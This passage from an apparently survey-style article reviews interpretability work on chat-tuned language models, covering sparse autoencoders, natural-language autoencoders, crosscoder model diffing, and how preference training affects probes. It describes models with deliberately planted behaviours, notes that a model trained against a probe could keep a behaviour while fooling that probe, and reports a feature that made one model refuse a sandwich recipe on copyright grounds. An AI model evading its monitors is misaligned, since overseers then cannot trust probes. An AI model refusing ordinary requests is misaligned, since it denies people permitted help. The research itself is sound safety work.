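FAST also allowed longer texts than the other methods, up to 8,192 tokens instead of 2,048. To rule this out as the cause, Li and colleagues limited FAST to 2,048 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and reconstruction hardly changed. They also put 512 tokens of unrelated text before each conversation. This made the updates to the SAE noisier, as their explanation predicts, but they measured the noise early in training and did not test how readable the finished features were.

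The chat model was the same in all three conditions, yet the share of readable features tripled, so at least some of the poor results on chat models came from the SAEs' training data. Even 21 percent may be far below what is possible with this model, because Galichin and colleagues trained their base SAEs on about 50 times as much text. The grading was lenient, though, because a feature can look consistent in its five strongest examples and still fire weakly on many other kinds of text.

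These results can't show whether tuning made the features less readable, because the comparison includes no base models. If an SAE trained with equal care on the base version of Llama-3.2-3B found 40 percent high-quality features, the chat model would still be harder to read. Readability scores for both a base model and its chat version are hard to find, if any exist. The transfer studies measure reconstruction rather than readability, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* scored features in one instruct model, Apertus 8B, and in the much smaller, unrelated Pythia 160M.

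A proper test would require training SAEs on the base and chat versions of a model with the same recipe, using both pretraining text and conversations for each. Using pretraining text alone would put the chat model at a disadvantage. Using only each model's typical text would make it impossible to distinguish the effect of tuning from the effect of the text. The scoring would also need to be repeated several times, with different examples and different models writing the descriptions. On a model with public intermediate checkpoints, such as Olmo 3, the same test could separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training.

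### Turning activations into text

Large interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain a whole model. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that do this, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

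Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced a "turn-averaged" version of SAEs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that people can read a model's own neurons directly, without a learned dictionary, because each neuron has a concise description that predicts when it fires. This would make base and chat models easier to compare, since both have the same set of neurons and there is no SAE training to confuse the result. Descriptions written before tuning could still mislead, because tuning can change how a neuron fires, as DPO did with the toxic neurons in GPT-2.

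The Jacobian lens, another alternative, uses the model's gradients to build a linear map for each layer, which reads out the concepts represented there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations, building a map for each group and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings. In their tests, the new version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

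Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of features with ordinary prose. They started with two copies of the model under study. One receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other sees only z and produces a reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

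‖h − ĥ‖²

so the description has to contain enough information to rebuild the activation. Nothing in this objective requires z to be readable or true. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalised the writer for straying too far. The finished systems explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations of Claude models.

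The descriptions helped researchers trace a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. They suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. The researchers also tested whether a description reflects something the model uses. While Claude was planning a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to mention a mouse, rebuilt the activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference, which changed the rhyme about half the time.

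However, the descriptions sometimes include invented details. If a text mentions a dynasty, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. These descriptions are harder to check than SAE labels, because one test of a label covers every time the feature fires, while each activation gets a new description that needs its own check.

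Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on chat models, so such tools can evidently still read a good deal after post-training. Without results for the base versions, though, we can't tell whether they can read less than before. The researchers trained the method on text resembling pretraining data but use it to examine conversations. Li and colleagues got far more readable SAE features by training on whole conversations, and the same change might improve the method's descriptions.

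## Can the features that chat tuning adds be identified?

Someone who has both the base model and the chat model can study the change between them, which should be a smaller job than explaining either model in full. This approach is called model diffing. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) gives two reasons for it: fine-tuning makes more targeted changes than pretraining, and many of the behaviours that worry people, such as flattering the user, emerge during fine-tuning.

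SAEs trained separately on each model can't be compared directly, because each training run produces its own dictionary, and feature 2,026 in one has no connection with feature 2,026 in the other.

### One dictionary for two models

The crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced in a preliminary research note, avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both models:

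1. Both models read the same text. At each token, researchers record the pair of activations from the same layer, h_base and h_chat.
2. An encoder turns the pair into a single list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, which the two models share.
3. Each feature has two directions, d_base and d_chat. The crosscoder rebuilds the base activation by adding up the base directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, and does the same for the chat activation with the chat directions.
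4. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to minimise

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where ĥ is a rebuilt activation and the sum runs over all features. The last term is the sparsity penalty. It charges each feature for its strength times the combined length of its two directions.

If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat activations, its base direction should shrink towards zero. Researchers therefore classify features by relative norm:

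½ × [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

If a feature's chat and base directions both have length 2, its relative norm is 0.5 and it counts as shared. If the base direction instead has length 0.1, the relative norm is 0.975 and the feature is chat-only. Swapping those two lengths gives 0.025, which makes the feature base-only. The usual cut-offs are 0.9 and above for chat-only, 0.1 and below for base-only, and 0.4 to 0.6 for shared. A feature with a chat direction of length 2 and a base direction of length 1 has a relative norm of 0.75, so it belongs to none of the three groups.

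### Shared features that look new

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder of this kind on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and chat logs. Of its 73,728 features, 53,569 came out as shared, 1,437 as base-only and 3,176 as chat-only. About two thirds of the chat-only features were artefacts of the sparsity penalty rather than features added by chat tuning. The penalty can make a shared feature look chat-only in two ways.

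Minder and colleagues call one of these **complete shrinkage**. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat activation and one of length 0.5 to the base activation, and λ is 1. If the crosscoder rebuilds a length a of the base vector, the loss for the base model is

(0.5 − a)² + a

which is 0.25 when a is 0 and 0.5 when a is 0.5. Leaving the concept out of the base reconstruction is cheaper than including it. For the chat model the loss is (1 − a)² + a, which is lowest at a = 0.5, so the chat direction survives. The relative norm comes out as 1, although the concept is half as strong in the base model as in the chat model and the correct value is 0.75.

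In **latent decoupling**, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. If the concept has strength 3 and both directions have length 1, one shared feature adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the penalty. Two separate features add 3 × (0 + 1) + 3 × (1 + 0), which is also 6, so the penalty does not discourage the split. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 percent of the pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts. That fits the feature drift that Galichin and colleagues described, in which the chat model uses an old direction in new contexts.

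To test a supposedly chat-only feature, the researchers take its chat direction and find the multiple β that best accounts for the base model's activations, by minimising

Σ ‖β f d_chat − h_base‖²

over many tokens. They repeat this for the chat activations and divide the base value by the chat value. Suppose a feature fires on 100 tokens, and the concept is present at equal strength in all 100 chat activations and in 80 of the base ones. The ratio is then 0.8, and the feature is not really new. A ratio near 0 means that the base model lacks the concept on those tokens. Running the test separately on what the crosscoder rebuilt and on what it missed identifies the artefact, since shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error and decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction.

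The remedy is BatchTopK, a different way of enforcing sparsity. It drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, here an average of 100 per token. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes a short base direction to zero, and the limit discourages splitting a shared concept because that would use two features instead of one. Minder and colleagues compared the two designs on five pairs of models. In the table, "exclusive" means a relative norm of at least 0.9, and "false" means the feature failed the test with a ratio above 0.6.

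| Earlier model → later model | Exclusive features, original penalty | False | Exclusive features, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B → chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B → chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-1B → chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat → medical version | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B → more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

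The number of features that chat tuning appears to have added to Gemma depends on the cutoff, and no cutoff is obviously right, so 134 can't be taken as the total. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms, Minder and colleagues found 301 with ratios below 0.2 and 2,035 with ratios below 0.6. For the original design, the numbers were 13 and 982.

BatchTopK also favours shared features. It selects a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone, so it may never select some features that chat tuning really added. The researchers tried selecting features separately for each model, which produced more chat-only features but did not increase the number that passed the test.

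*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, had earlier reported that features exclusive to one model are hard to interpret because they tend to fire often and on unrelated things. The artefacts may explain this. In Minder and colleagues' original-style crosscoder, the chat-only features most affected by the artefacts were also the hardest to interpret. The BatchTopK features showed no such pattern. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, warns that the way a dictionary is trained can produce properties that researchers then attribute to the models.

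### What the surviving features represent

Many of the chat-only features that BatchTopK found in Gemma concern the kind of request the user makes and how the model should respond. Some fire when the user asks for a summary or a rewrite, when the user states something false, or when the request lacks necessary information. One appears to track how long an answer the user wants. Another fires on personal questions, and much more strongly on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?" (57 versus 16).

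Several of the added features concern refusal, but they have different triggers. One fires on a question about building a bomb but not on a hostile remark about French people, and another does the reverse. Minder and colleagues added each feature to the chat model's activations while the model processed the question "How do I make cheese?". With the feature for harmful instructions, the reply was that the model couldn't explain how to make cheese at home, and it cited the need for safety precautions. With the feature for stereotypes, added at five times the strength, the reply warned against generalising about groups of people. Both replies then went on to discuss making cheese. A single difference-in-means direction for refusal would blend these triggers.

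To find out how much of the chat model's behaviour the features explain, the researchers added the chat-only features' contributions to the base model's activation and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. On 512 conversations, they measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the chat model's usual ones. Of the top 3,176 BatchTopK features, the half with the highest relative norms closed 50 percent of the gap on tokens 2 to 10 of the response, and the other half closed 6 percent. In the original design, ranking features by relative norm did not identify the ones that mattered, but ranking them by the new test did.

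Using every feature in the dictionary closed 78 percent of the gap near the start of responses, but only 59 percent over whole responses, where the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did. The features therefore explain fairly well how a chat model begins its answer, including whether it refuses, but explain much less well how it continues.

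About 40 percent of the chat-only features fire mainly on the chat template's markers. Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at these markers and the base model's everywhere else, which closed the gap between the two models about as well as the best half of the features did. Researchers who strip out the template to make a comparison fair may therefore be removing the tokens that carry much of the chat behaviour.

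But base models have had little training on these markers, so some chat-only features may reflect little more than the chat model's training on its own format. The problem was bad enough in the Llama models that the researchers replaced several markers with ordinary tokens.

### Reserving space for differences

The BatchTopK crosscoder found no exclusive features in the medical model or in the model with extra reinforcement learning. Either the training added none, or the crosscoder was not sensitive enough to find them. To improve sensitivity, later designs set aside part of the dictionary for differences between models.

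Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, assign each feature in advance to model A, model B or both. A feature assigned to A has no direction in B. They tested this dedicated-feature crosscoder on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially with a small dictionary, but usually produced more false positives. They argue that this tradeoff is worthwhile for a safety audit, because someone can check a false positive but not a feature that the method missed.

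They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, reserving 5 percent of the features for differences between the models. Among the features assigned to Qwen, they found one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and among those assigned to Llama, one for American exceptionalism. Steering with either feature changed the answers of the model it was assigned to and had almost no effect on the other model. The Qwen feature appeared in all three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and the Llama feature appeared in two. Most of the supposedly exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

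Both models in that comparison were already tuned. In preliminary tests on a base model and its fine-tuned version, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", where each model's exclusive features resemble the other's, much as in latent decoupling. The design also can't measure how much tuning adds, because the researcher sets the number of exclusive features in advance.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, built a version for narrow fine-tuning, where a model learns one specific thing. Such training changes the activations slightly and on few texts, so a standard crosscoder gains more by spending its limited places on common shared features. Their loss has an extra term,

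‖(h_tuned − h_before) − Σ f (d_tuned − d_before)‖²

which rewards the dictionary for rebuilding the change itself. The sum covers only the 80 percent of features that they reserve for differences, so shared features can't absorb the change. To strengthen the signal, they also have each model answer prompts from a general collection, then run both models on both sets of answers.

They tested the design on ten models in which researchers had planted a behaviour. Two had been trained to treat false claims as true, such as that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F for cakes. One had been trained to hint at the word "gold" without saying it, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. The other six had been trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and their harmful behaviour had spread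 beyond those topics.

For each model, Kassem and colleagues examined the three features with the most lopsided relative norms. They counted a method as successful if both the effect of steering with one of these features and the texts that activated it most strongly matched the planted behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. The best rival based on sparse dictionaries, a crosscoder with designated shared features, succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. When the researchers compared two identical copies of a model, every relative norm fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method doesn't seem to produce false differences.

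The gap between ten out of ten and six out of ten is less decisive than it looks, because all four cases that the rival missed were Llama models, and three of them had the same kind of planted misbehaviour. The Activation Difference Lens, which needs no dictionary, did about as well overall and better on the liking for cats, though it uses an AI agent that can keep questioning the model. Most of the starting models were already chat models, so the results provide little evidence about what changes when a base model is turned into a chat model.

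### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A dictionary can also cover more than two models. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained SFT and reinforcement-learning versions of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics data. For each base model, they fitted one crosscoder to the base and the two models trained from it. Each feature has one direction per model, and its attribution score for a model is the length of that model's direction divided by the sum of all three lengths. If the lengths are 0.1 for the base model, 1.8 for the SFT model and 0.1 for the reinforcement-learning model, the feature's score for the SFT model is 0.9.

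SFT produced many features with high scores of this kind, and reinforcement learning produced far fewer. The SFT features also appeared early. Shi and colleagues compared checkpoints with the base model and found that many of the 50 most distinctive SFT features persisted from one checkpoint to the next, while the list for reinforcement learning kept changing until near the end of training.

Their crosscoder uses the original sparsity penalty, so an unknown share of the SFT features may be artefacts. The contrast between the two methods is more believable, because the same penalty applied to both and earlier studies also found that SFT changed weights and activations more. The training covered only mathematical reasoning. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) applies crosscoders to six preference-training methods.

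Shi and colleagues also looked for features behind the reinforcement-learning models' gains on other subjects. They took questions that the base model got wrong and its reinforcement-learning version got right. They found 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger that were stronger after training on all five sets of questions. Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail on 14 to 46 percent of the questions, and setting them to a high value made the base models succeed on 12.5 to 56 percent.

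The choice of questions makes these effects look larger. The base models had failed on every question, so any disturbance that changed their answers could raise their scores but not lower them. Random guessing on a question with four options would be right a quarter of the time, more than the smallest gains. The larger gains are harder to explain this way, and suggest that reinforcement learning partly strengthened features that the base models already had.

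Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, avoid the problem of deciding which features are exclusive. In each layer, they keep the base model's MLP neurons and train a sparse dictionary T to supply whatever the tuned model does differently:

MLP_tuned(x) ≈ MLP_base(x) + T(x)

Every feature in T therefore describes part of the change. Between 0.1 and 10 active features per token were enough, compared with 20 to 200 for dictionaries that describe a whole MLP. This supports the idea that the change is simpler than the model.

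The main test compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from it. Only about 9 percent of the features had an obvious link to reasoning, such as promoting the word "Wait". About 48 percent looked like ordinary language features and 37 percent concerned technical subjects. Someone who read only the labels would have had trouble working out the purpose of the training. Removing 2.5 percent of the features from the adapter more than halved response length without lowering accuracy on three of four benchmarks. The method leaves out changes to attention. Also, a feature in T may just correct for an old computation that tuning has slightly rotated or rescaled.

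### New features or old ones used differently

No crosscoder reliably separates a concept the model learned during tuning from one it already had and now uses on different occasions. Minder and colleagues list this among the main limits of their work. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a partial solution. Researchers train an SAE on the base model with ordinary text, then continue training it on different combinations of model and text: the base model with the fine-tuning data, the tuned model with ordinary text, and the tuned model with the fine-tuning data. A feature that appears only in the last combination probably came from the fine-tuning, because neither the fine-tuning data nor the tuned model produced it alone.

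Full chat tuning is a harder case than most of these tests. A narrow fine-tune may be hard for a standard crosscoder to detect, but the researchers know what they planted, and one to three features usually account for it. Chat tuning changes tone, format, refusals and much else at once, and nobody has a list of the correct features to check against. Success on planted behaviours is therefore weak evidence that a crosscoder would find an unexpected behaviour in an ordinary chat model. The copyright feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B is better evidence, because they hadn't known to look for it and steering with it could make the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds.

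Diffing also needs the weights of both models, so if a commercial developer publishes neither version, only the developer can do it. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how the model's ability to recognise tests developed during training. Even with full access, the result depends on what the "base" model has already learned. Olmo 3 saw instruction data before post-training began, so a crosscoder fitted to its base and chat versions could class instruction-following features as shared even if that data had produced them.

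## Do preference methods weaken the signals that probes read?

Comparing a base model with a finished chat model can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the chat model also went through SFT. A better test is to train several copies of the same model, each with a different preference method, and fit a new probe to each result. If a new probe does worse than one fitted on the starting model, that method has made the signal harder to read, and refitting the probe won't help.

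### The DPO loss

DPO trains on a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before training, π_ref, and minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β scales the changes in log-probability. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3. The term inside σ is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5, σ(0.5) is about 0.62, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47. Before training, both changes were 0, so the loss was about 0.69.

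DPO's calculation uses only four output probabilities, so it doesn't directly preserve or weaken a direction for truth or harm. Any effect it has on a probe is a side effect.

The side effect can still be large, because the probabilities come from the activations. *MetaSteer* (2026) gives the simplest case, a choice between two possible next tokens:

log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) = h·(e₊ − e₋)

where h is the activation after the last layer, and e₊ and e₋ are the vectors that the model uses to score the two tokens. Lowering the loss pushes h along e₊ − e₋. The push is proportional to β(1 − σ), which is 0.05 at the start of training and 0.038 in the example above, so it weakens as the model learns the preference. With whole answers, the equation holds exactly only at the point where the two answers first differ.

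For a probe on that last activation, the effect depends on the angle between e₊ − e₋ and the probe's direction. But most probes read the middle layers, where there is no such simple rule, so answering the question requires an experiment.

### Six methods on three models

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* compares six preference methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. All the training data came from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers rated by AI. After training, the researchers recorded each model's activation at the end of 10,000 preferred answers and their rejected counterparts, and subtracted one from the other. At every layer, they fitted a logistic regression to tell "preferred minus rejected" from "rejected minus preferred", and they reported the best layer. The table gives the AUCs.

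| Method | What it learns from | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.851 | 0.906 | 0.938 |
| PPO | rewards for the model's own answers | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.938 |
| SimPO | pairs of answers, without a frozen copy of the model | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.938 |
| DPO | pairs of answers, with a frozen copy | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.908 |
| ORPO | pairs of answers, plus imitation of the preferred one | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.912 |
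| GRPO | rewards for several of the model's own answers, relative to their average | 0.904 | 0.959 | 0.967 |
| KTO | single answers labelled good or bad | 0.971 | 0.980 | 0.988 |

KTO and GRPO made preferred and rejected answers easier to tell apart in all three models. PPO and SimPO had almost no effect on this. DPO and ORPO made the answers harder to tell apart in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM.

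ORPO's result may simply reflect general damage to the models. On MT-Bench, where a judge model grades answers out of 10, ORPO cut Llama's average from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41. A model that can no longer write good answers may well no longer represent what makes an answer good. DPO is more informative because the probes got worse even though answer quality held up, at 6.45 for Llama and 7.39 for Qwen. If the probe scores follow bell curves, DPO reduced class separation by about 12 percent in Llama and 14 percent in Qwen. Probe accuracy fell from 84.4 to 80.3 percent in Llama and from 89.0 to 84.7 percent in Qwen, so the signal weakened but was far from lost.

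### How solid is the DPO result?

The comparison starts from instruct models, which their developers had already tuned, so it measures the effect of additional preference training. Any effect of earlier training on the signal is already in the baseline.

The additional training was also very light. The researchers trained small adapters (LoRA) on the attention layers, mostly with a learning rate of 0.0000005, and left the models' own weights unchanged. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained adapters of the same size on preferences with a learning rate 200 times higher. PPO and SimPO may have preserved the signal only because they hardly changed the models.

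That makes the drop under DPO harder to understand, since DPO and SimPO shared the same data, learning rate, batch size and adapters. One changed the AUC by at most 0.001 and the other lowered it by 0.030 in two models. The study explains the difference by saying that DPO treats each pair as a classification problem, whereas SimPO belongs with PPO among the methods that improve a model iteratively. But SimPO trains on fixed pairs of answers too. Its loss is

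−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

where |y| is the length of an answer in tokens and γ is a margin. It differs from DPO in dropping the frozen copy, correcting for length and demanding a margin, and any of these might matter. The probe results come without error margins, so it is also unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs.

The explanation for KTO has a similar problem. The researchers attribute KTO's gain to loss aversion, meaning that the method penalises bad answers more than it rewards good ones, but the listed settings weight both equally. The gain may come partly from a difference in the test pairs. The researchers took the pairs for each probe from the version of UltraFeedback that matched the training method, and only KTO's version was made of single labelled answers. Running those pairs through the untrained model would show how much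 of the gain came from KTO. This doubt applies less to GRPO, because PPO used the same version of the data as GRPO and did not change the score.

All the scores may also be too high. Each pair can produce two mirror-image examples, Δ and −Δ, and a probe that has learned one has effectively learned the other. The study's description of how it split the data doesn't rule out that one example landed in the training set and the other in the test set. If that happened, the probe was partly tested on pairs it was trained on.

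The study also used SAEs and crosscoders to look for the cause of these changes. The researchers trained a new SAE on each model and concluded that preference training consistently makes activations harder to reconstruct, but their figures don't show this. They placed each SAE at the layer where that model's probe had worked best, so many comparisons are between different layers. In the three cases where the layer was the same before and after training, the share of variance explained differed by at most 0.006. They trained each SAE on only 200,000 tokens, compared with two billion for the base SAEs of Galichin and colleagues. The reported settings also contain an error, since the study follows feature number 15,132 in Llama but lists a dictionary of only 4,096 features.

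From the crosscoders, the researchers concluded that DPO mainly rotated features that the two models share, and that ORPO weakened them. They sorted features by

ρ = ‖d_trained‖ / (‖d_start‖ + ‖d_trained‖)

so that a feature with equally long directions in both models has a ρ of 0.5. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, everything above 0.5 counted as exclusive to the trained model. A feature whose direction grew from 2.0 to 2.1 would therefore be "new". Under the usual cut-off for crosscoders, the starting model's direction would have to be at most a fifth as long as the trained model's. About 95 percent of the features were also dead by the end of training. The probes give some reason to think that DPO weakened the signal, but the crosscoders add little about how.

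### Base models and other preference data

In an independent check that started from true base models, Galatolo and Beloucif fitted preference probes on base and preference-trained versions of Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 0.6B, using 500 labelled examples from each of three datasets. Accuracy rose in six of the nine comparisons and fell in three. No change exceeded 2.1 points in either direction, and most margins of error were larger than that. On UltraFeedback, the Llama probe's accuracy rose from 60.2 to 62.3 percent.

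These accuracies are much lower than the 84.4 percent that the six-method study found for a model of the same family and size on a version of the same collection. That study used twenty times as many training pairs, which could explain some of the gap, and mirror-image examples could explain some of the rest. More data doesn't always help, though. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), a linear probe fitted on 32,000 pairs picked the preferred reply about 61 percent of the time. That test used HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgments on which people agree only about 63 percent of the time.

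A preference probe also reads something much vaguer than truth or harm. Raters may prefer an answer because it is correct, polite, long or neatly laid out, and the probe can use any of these qualities. Galatolo and Beloucif found that the probe's errors on one dataset, Nectar, tended to involve pairs of answers of unequal length. Preference training might weaken this kind of probe without affecting a lie detector, or the reverse.

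Activations can nonetheless carry a judgment that is missing from a model's output. When Galatolo and Beloucif asked the tuned Qwen 3 0.6B which of two answers was better, it did no better than chance on any of the three collections, while probes on the same model were 58 to 76 percent accurate. Probes can lose this advantage on larger models. When asked, Gemma 3 4B picked the preferred answer in 85 percent of Nectar pairs, compared with about 79 percent for its probe.

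Galatolo and Beloucif's most worrying result is that tuning can weaken the signal for people whose tastes differ from those in the training data. They used PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in many countries, and grouped the conversations by the raters' location and age. The average activations for preferred and rejected answers were clearly apart in the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, but much closer together or identical in the tuned version. On the standard collections, tuning had moved the averages up to 40 percent further apart. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that alignment erases preferences other than the ones it trains on.

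"Erases" is too strong for this evidence, which consists mainly of distances between averages. A probe can still separate two groups whose averages have moved closer, either because they differ along some other direction or because the spread within each group has also shrunk. Measuring probe accuracy on PRISM before and after tuning would settle the question. The idea is plausible, though, and if it is right, standard preference collections are a poor place to look for losses, because they contain the distinctions that training reinforces.

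Results from a chat model's successive training stages also suggest that preference methods don't generally weaken the signals that probes read. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probes the four public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B for information that the model has to track in its prompt. Probe accuracy rose from 78.7 percent in the base model to 95.3 percent after SFT, then stayed level through DPO and RLVR. The model's own recall failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after SFT, then to 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. Keeping track of the prompt helps with almost any answer, though, so a preference method would be unlikely to disturb it in any case.

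### Preference training through style features

If preference training mostly changes how answers look, it might leave the directions for honesty and harm largely alone. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, tested what the training signal rewards by forcing all the learning to pass through features with labels. They froze the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and took existing SAEs for one layer of each. A small trainable adapter then decided, at every token, which SAE features to strengthen or weaken:

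x′ = x + Dv

where x is the activation, D contains the SAE's feature directions, and v lists the adapter's adjustments, most of them zero. Ferrao and colleagues trained the adapter with the SimPO loss on UltraFeedback, plus a penalty on the size of v.

They used a language model to sort the features by their descriptions. "Alignment" features concern ideas such as ethics, safety and honesty, and "style" features concern presentation, such as punctuation, lists and markdown. Then they switched off the adapter's adjustments to one group at a time and measured how much of the loss improvement disappeared.

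| SimPO loss | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| With the adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Adjustments to alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Adjustments to style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |

In the 2B model, the style adjustments accounted for 58 percent of the improvement and the alignment adjustments for 1 percent. In the 9B model, the shares were 21 and 6 percent, so most of the improvement there depended on neither group alone. Per feature, style contributed about 37 times as much as alignment in the 2B model and nearly 6 times as much in the 9B model.

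Ferrao and colleagues also report that the adapter cut the alignment features' share of active features by 44 percent in the 2B model and 54 percent in the 9B model, which could suggest that preference training suppresses concepts such as honesty. Part of the drop occurs because style features took up a larger share. In the 2B model, their share rose from about 19 to 50 percent, so the combined share of all other features had to fall. The share of features in neither group fell by about 35 percent.

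A bigger problem is that the adapter damaged the models in ways that ordinary preference training doesn't. It reduced the 9B model's score on the GSM8K maths problems from 76 percent to 0, whereas a version fully trained with SimPO scored 78. It also reduced the model's win rate against the reference answers on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.7 to 0.2 percent. The experiment therefore shows how a model can lower the preference loss when style is the easiest thing to change, but it doesn't show what full training changes.

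A follow-up supports the idea that style serves as a shortcut. Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that couldn't alter style features. TruthfulQA scores, which measure whether a model avoids common misconceptions, were 60.1 instead of 56.1 in the 2B model and 62.8 instead of 62.1 in the 9B model. The larger model's win rate recovered slightly, to 5.6 percent. A preference probe's high score after training may therefore partly reflect greater sensitivity to formatting.

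### Using a probe to choose the training data

None of these experiments used the probe in training, but some researchers now use probes to provide a training signal. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), for example, probes detect invented names and other entities in a model's text and grade its attempts to correct or retract them. A probe may catch behaviour that a reader of the output would miss. However, the model could learn to get good grades from the probe while keeping the behaviour, and the probe would then no longer be reliable as a monitor.

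Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried this on the base version of Gemma 3 1B. They fitted toxicity probes on 500 of the model's replies to hostile online comments, using labels from a text classifier, and then used the probes in two ways.

For DPO, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and the probe scored them for toxicity. The least toxic reply to each comment became the preferred answer, and the most toxic became the rejected one. Training then used the ordinary DPO loss, so the probe affected only the choice of pairs. In a control run, the text classifier chose the pairs.

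With SFT, the probe entered the loss itself:

loss = −log p(x) + λ · p_probe(h)

where x is the training text, h is the average activation at the probe's layer, and p_probe is the probability of toxicity that the probe assigns. The training text was itself toxic, to see if the penalty could stop the model from picking up the tone. Here the training adjusts the activations directly to lower the probe's score.

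Wehner and Fritz then tested probes that were fitted before training but never used in it, as well as new probes fitted afterwards. Before training, 22 to 23 percent of the model's replies were toxic.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, earlier probes | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, classifier chooses pairs | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
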